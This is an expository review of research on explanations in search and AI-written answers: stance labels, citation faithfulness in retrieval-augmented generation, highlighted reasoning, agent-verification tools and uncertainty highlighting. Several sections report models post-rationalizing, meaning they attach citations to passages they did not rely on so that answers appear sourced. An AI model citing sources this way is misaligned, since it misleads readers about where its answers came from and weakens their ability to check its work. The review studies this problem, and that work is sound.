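Some explanations concern a program that adds information to search results. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied 203 people with strong opinions on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. One group saw ordinary results. Another saw a label on each result showing whether the page was for, against or neutral. A third group saw the same labels, and the snippet words that LIME had identified as most important to each label were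 highlighted in the label's colour.

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether people would read a wider range of views. They measured the diversity of each person's clicks with the Shannon index:

$$H=-\sum_s p_s\ln p_s$$

Here *p*ₛ is the share of clicks on pages with stance *s*. The index is 0 if all clicks go to one stance and about 1.1 if they are evenly divided among the three stances. On results pages with a balanced ranking, the index averaged 0.24 without labels, 0.55 with labels, and 0.63 with labels and highlights.

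Across all the results pages, both versions with labels significantly increased diversity, but adding highlights to the labels had no further detectable effect (p = 0.723). The study also found no evidence that either display changed people's opinions.

Part of the increase came from people clicking fewer neutral pages, which filled the top four places in the balanced ranking. Wu and colleagues acknowledge it is debatable whether more diverse or more neutral reading is better.

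Participants had little chance to benefit from the highlights. The study included only pages that the program had labelled correctly, so nobody could use a highlight to catch a wrong label. Wrong labels would be common in practice, since the program's average F1 over the three labels was only 0.72. The highlights were also incomplete, because they could appear only in the snippet, while the program also used other parts of the page. One participant nevertheless questioned whether the highlighted words were a suitable basis for judging a page's stance.

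### Why search engines rarely use these methods

In July 2025, researchers met for a workshop on explainability at SIGIR, an annual conference on information retrieval. In *Report on the Workshop on Explainability in Information Retrieval (WExIR)*, Heuss, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that working search systems rarely use the explainability methods developed in research, and that users "do not seem to use explanations much" when a system offers them. The report gives no usage figures, but none of the 12 people Juneja and co-workers interviewed had noticed the panels.

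Workshop participants suggested three reasons: developers lack ready-made tools, explanations may be a novelty that people stop noticing once they care mainly about getting useful results, and explanations often give people nothing they can act on. Juneja's interviewees had asked for ways to act, such as help rewording a query or a button to reorder results.

Workshop participants still saw a need for explanations in high-stakes searches and when results don't match what people expect. Low overall use doesn't rule out this need, because searchers may need an explanation only on the rare occasions when results look wrong. Participants also expected the auditing requirements of the European Union's AI Act to increase interest in explanations. They noted that some search products had become less transparent by moving from ranked lists to AI-generated summaries.

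## Highlighted evidence in AI-written answers

Many systems that write answers instead of listing pages use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step finds a few passages, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. A numbered citation or coloured highlight then links part of the answer to a passage. Readers can take this link to mean both that the passage supports the sentence and that the sentence came from the passage, but either can be true without the other.

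### How marks get into an answer

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) describe three main ways to connect an answer to its sources:

- **The model marks its own answer.** A prompt or extra training leads it to write citations or tags along with the text. These marks are more generated text, and nothing forces them to reflect the calculation that produced the sentence.
- **A separate step adds the marks afterwards.** A program looks for a passage that supports each sentence, often with a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another.
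- **An attribution method measures each passage's effect.** The simplest version is leave-one-out, applied to whole passages and the probability of the answer.

Only the attribution method measures what the model used, but when two passages state the same fact, it can give both a score near zero. Removing whole sentences can also miss finer influences, according to van Dort and Heuss.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how the marks can differ. A user asks for the capital of Germany. Passage 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and passage 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that learned the capital in training would probably answer "Berlin" without either passage. A matching program would still mark passage 1. The model might cite passage 1, or both passages because both contain the word "Berlin". An attribution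 method would attribute little of the answer to either passage.

A reader needs passage 1 to check the answer, whether or not the model used that passage, but should see no citation if they want to know where the answer came from.

### Citations of passages the model didn't need

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a retrieved passage that affected the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from its training and then attaches a passage that fits. The resulting citation can look exactly like a faithful one.

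Citing a passage the model didn't rely on does little harm to a reader who opens the passage and understands it. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about law and medicine, where the documents can be too complex to check easily. A reader may then accept an answer because it seems to come from a trusted source, when the model relied on what it had learned in training.

To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to write answers with citations. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone was no reason to cite that passage.

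The model cited the altered passage for the statement in 12% of cases when that passage was chosen at random. The figure was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These figures cover only the new answers that repeated the original statement.

The abstract presents 57% as a share of citations, but the figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower. When a citation moves, it shows that the model was matching words in the second run, but the model may still have used the original passage in the first. Nor can we conclude that the model used the passage just because the citation stays put.

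Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and planted four consecutive words from its answer. They also measured how often the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything, a comparison that Wallat and colleagues had left out.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt. (The summary mentions the Joker, so with the extra words it comes close to stating the answer.)

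The comparison matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Without planting, 100% of these passages were cited, because the researchers had selected them for that reason. After planting, 79% to 90% were cited somewhere in the new answer. Counting citations anywhere in the answer can therefore mislead, because the 79% to 90% looks like strong evidence of post-rationalization without the baseline. This problem doesn't account for the 55% in the earlier study, which counted only citations for the planted statement.

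Without planting, the citation rate for retrieved passages that the answer hadn't cited was zero, so planting caused all the citations in the table. Other researchers made Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search by training the same model to search, rewarding it for correct final answers.

| Source of the questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
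| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Rewarding correct answers evidently did not make the citations much more faithful. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. All the models also received the same passages and did no searching. The rates are well below 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and counting rules, so the difference isn't evidence that citations have improved since 2024.

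### Inside a model that cites

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to add a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence:

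$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{preference after copying}-\text{preference with the irrelevant document}}{\text{preference with the relevant document}-\text{preference with the irrelevant document}}$$

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the tendency to cite.

The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect. The question was identical in both runs, but the values at that word already reflected whether the same name appeared in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss had expected them to be, since a faithful citation should depend on how the model arrived at the answer. They suggest that whether the model cites depends on a partly separate process that relies on cues such as matching names.

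Their attempts to control the process support this. When they made the parts that favour citation 20% stronger, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed.

The evidence for name matching is weaker than it looks because the relevant and irrelevant documents contained different names, so names were bound to matter in the comparison. A better test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The study also covers one fairly small model and mostly single-fact questions.

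### Highlights that speed up checking and hide errors

In *HoT* ("highlighted chain of thought"), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's own marks affect readers. The marks link the answer to facts in the question. The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes out its reasoning with matching tags around the statements that use them. Software turns the tags into colours.

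The method made the models somewhat more accurate, by 2.6 percentage points on average for arithmetic. This gain doesn't show that the tags mark what a model used. When the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, the models still did 1.2 points better on average than with no tags.

In the user study, 63 students each judged whether ten answers were correct. The answers, to arithmetic and reading problems, came from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Everyone had up to two minutes per answer.

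| Measure | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights raised students' acceptance of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points and of wrong answers by 17.4 points, so the students became worse at telling them apart. On an even mix of correct and wrong answers, their accuracy would fall from 75.5% to 69.7%.

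Real systems are usually right more than half the time. If *m* is the share of answers that the model gets right, highlights break even when

$$84.48m+54.83(1-m)=78.82m+72.21(1-m)$$

$$m=\frac{17.38}{5.66+17.38}\approx 0.754$$

Highlights therefore raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, people miss more of the model's errors. The table applies the study's percentages to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time.

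| Reader's decision | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer | 709 | 760 |
| Rejects a correct answer | 191 | 140 |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 28 | 45 |
| Rejects a wrong answer | 72 | 55 |

With highlights, overall accuracy rises from 78.2% to 81.5%, but readers accept about 60% more wrong answers. They reject 51 fewer correct answers and accept 17 more wrong ones. The highlights therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

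A reader who accepted every answer without checking would be right 90% of the time. On these figures, checking with highlights is the most accurate option only when the model is right between 75% and 78% of the time. Above 78%, accepting every answer is more accurate. The main reason to check a better model's answers is to catch its rare errors, and the highlights made students worse at catching errors.

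Nguyen and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the effect on 17 sets of test questions. The estimated gain averaged 3.3 points, which includes the benefit of the model's own higher accuracy. The estimate was negative for a set of spatial reasoning questions on which the models with highlights were right only 59% to 72% of the time.

The break-even point is uncertain because the results vary by 20 to 30 points around each average. If those figures are standard deviations across students in groups of similar size, the drop on wrong answers is probably real, but the gain on correct ones could easily be due to chance. If the true gain were half as large, the break-even point would rise to 86%.

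The time limit may also have distorted the results. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have pushed the results in the direction the study found.

The wrong answers that people accepted show how highlighting can mislead. One question was how many field goals a football player had kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage described three, from 46, 19 and 37 yards, but the model answered two and did not highlight the 37-yard kick. A reader who checked only the highlighted text would have found two field goals, matching the answer, and missed the third.

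In a problem about the cost of a festival, the highlighted facts were right, but the model had skipped a subtraction. The highlighting showed where the numbers came from but could not show that a step was missing.

### Evidence outside the answer

Highlights may work better when they send readers to the sources. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool for checking web agents, programs that search and click through websites for a user. In 96 recorded tasks, the agents took about 12 steps on average, and only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer.

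After the agent finishes, a separate language model reads the log and selects the pages and details that led to the answer. HANSEL opens these pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place and highlights the details in red. In one example, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in Highland Park. The user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

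A model selects the details from a log of pages the agent visited, so it can't cite a page the agent never opened. The selection still depends on the model's judgment of what mattered. Reviewers considered 84% of the highlighted details valid. Sometimes the model had mistaken the agent's reasoning for text on the page.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary interface with source links for another four. Both interfaces included the agent's step-by-step log. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer rather than just spot the error.

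| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers submitted | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% (25 of 28) | 96.4% (27 of 28) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Average time for correct answers | 168 s | 130 s |
| "Made it easy to verify the agent's response" (1–5) | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| "Helped me identify potential problems" (1–5) | 2.6 | 4.0 |
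| Confidence in own answer (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time savings and higher ratings were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Participants felt much better equipped to find problems, yet they corrected only two more of the 28 wrong answers. With HANSEL, they still submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the tasks where the agent was wrong, while confidence rose by more than a point. Zhang, Hwang and Nam noticed that some people mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

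The HANSEL study showed no sign of the trade-off found in the HoT study, where people checked answers faster but accepted more errors. This may be because HoT's highlights keep readers within text the model wrote, whereas HANSEL leads them to pages that can contradict the answer. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. HANSEL also let people interact with the pages, so its benefits may not come from the highlights, although participants rated the highlights as its most useful feature.

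An empty display can also be informative. When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent noted that it was "answering using domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for this answer, so the user could tell that the agent had not looked it up. A program that matched sentences to sources afterwards might have found a page, making it seem that the agent had.

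### Text without a mark

Some systems highlight the claims that are most likely to be wrong. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe an answer stating that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. On a scale from 0 to 1, "Polish physicist" has an uncertainty of 0.08 and "1901" has 0.81. The prize was in 1903, so highlighting the date would direct the reader to the error.

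To train the system, the researchers had a model answer each question 20 more times and counted how many of these answers supported or contradicted each claim in the original:

$$u=\frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{\text{supporting answers}+\text{contradicting answers}}$$

The count excluded answers that didn't mention the claim. A small added network then learned to predict *u* from the model's internal values, so SPANUQ needs only one answer when in use.

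A reader who sees a few doubtful claims highlighted may assume that somebody has checked the rest, which is the reverse of the danger with evidence marks. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues warn of this but did not test it on users. Such an effect would be consistent with the earlier experiment on toxic comments, in which people seemed to overlook abusive passages that the model hadn't highlighted.

Unhighlighted text can still contain many errors. Human annotators checked 2,000 claims against references and found 18.6% of them wrong. When the fifth of claims that SPANUQ rated most uncertain was excluded, 10.5% of the rest were still wrong. An interface that highlighted only that fifth would therefore leave about 168 of the 372 wrong claims, or 45%, unmarked. The test answers averaged almost 16 claims each, so an average answer would have more than one unmarked error.

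The method has trouble catching some of these errors because it relies on disagreement between the answers. If a model repeats the same mistake in all 20 answers, the claim gets an uncertainty of zero. Among claims with *u* below 0.5, 8.6% were wrong. The marks also produce false alarms, since 22.3% of the claims at or above 0.5 were correct.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues recommend explaining in the interface that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, and avoiding designs that imply unmarked text has passed a check. An explanation may not be enough, because many people drew unsupported conclusions from SHAP after reading a short note about it. A designer could instead label every claim, including unchecked ones, but in an answer with 16 claims, the labels would cover most of the text.
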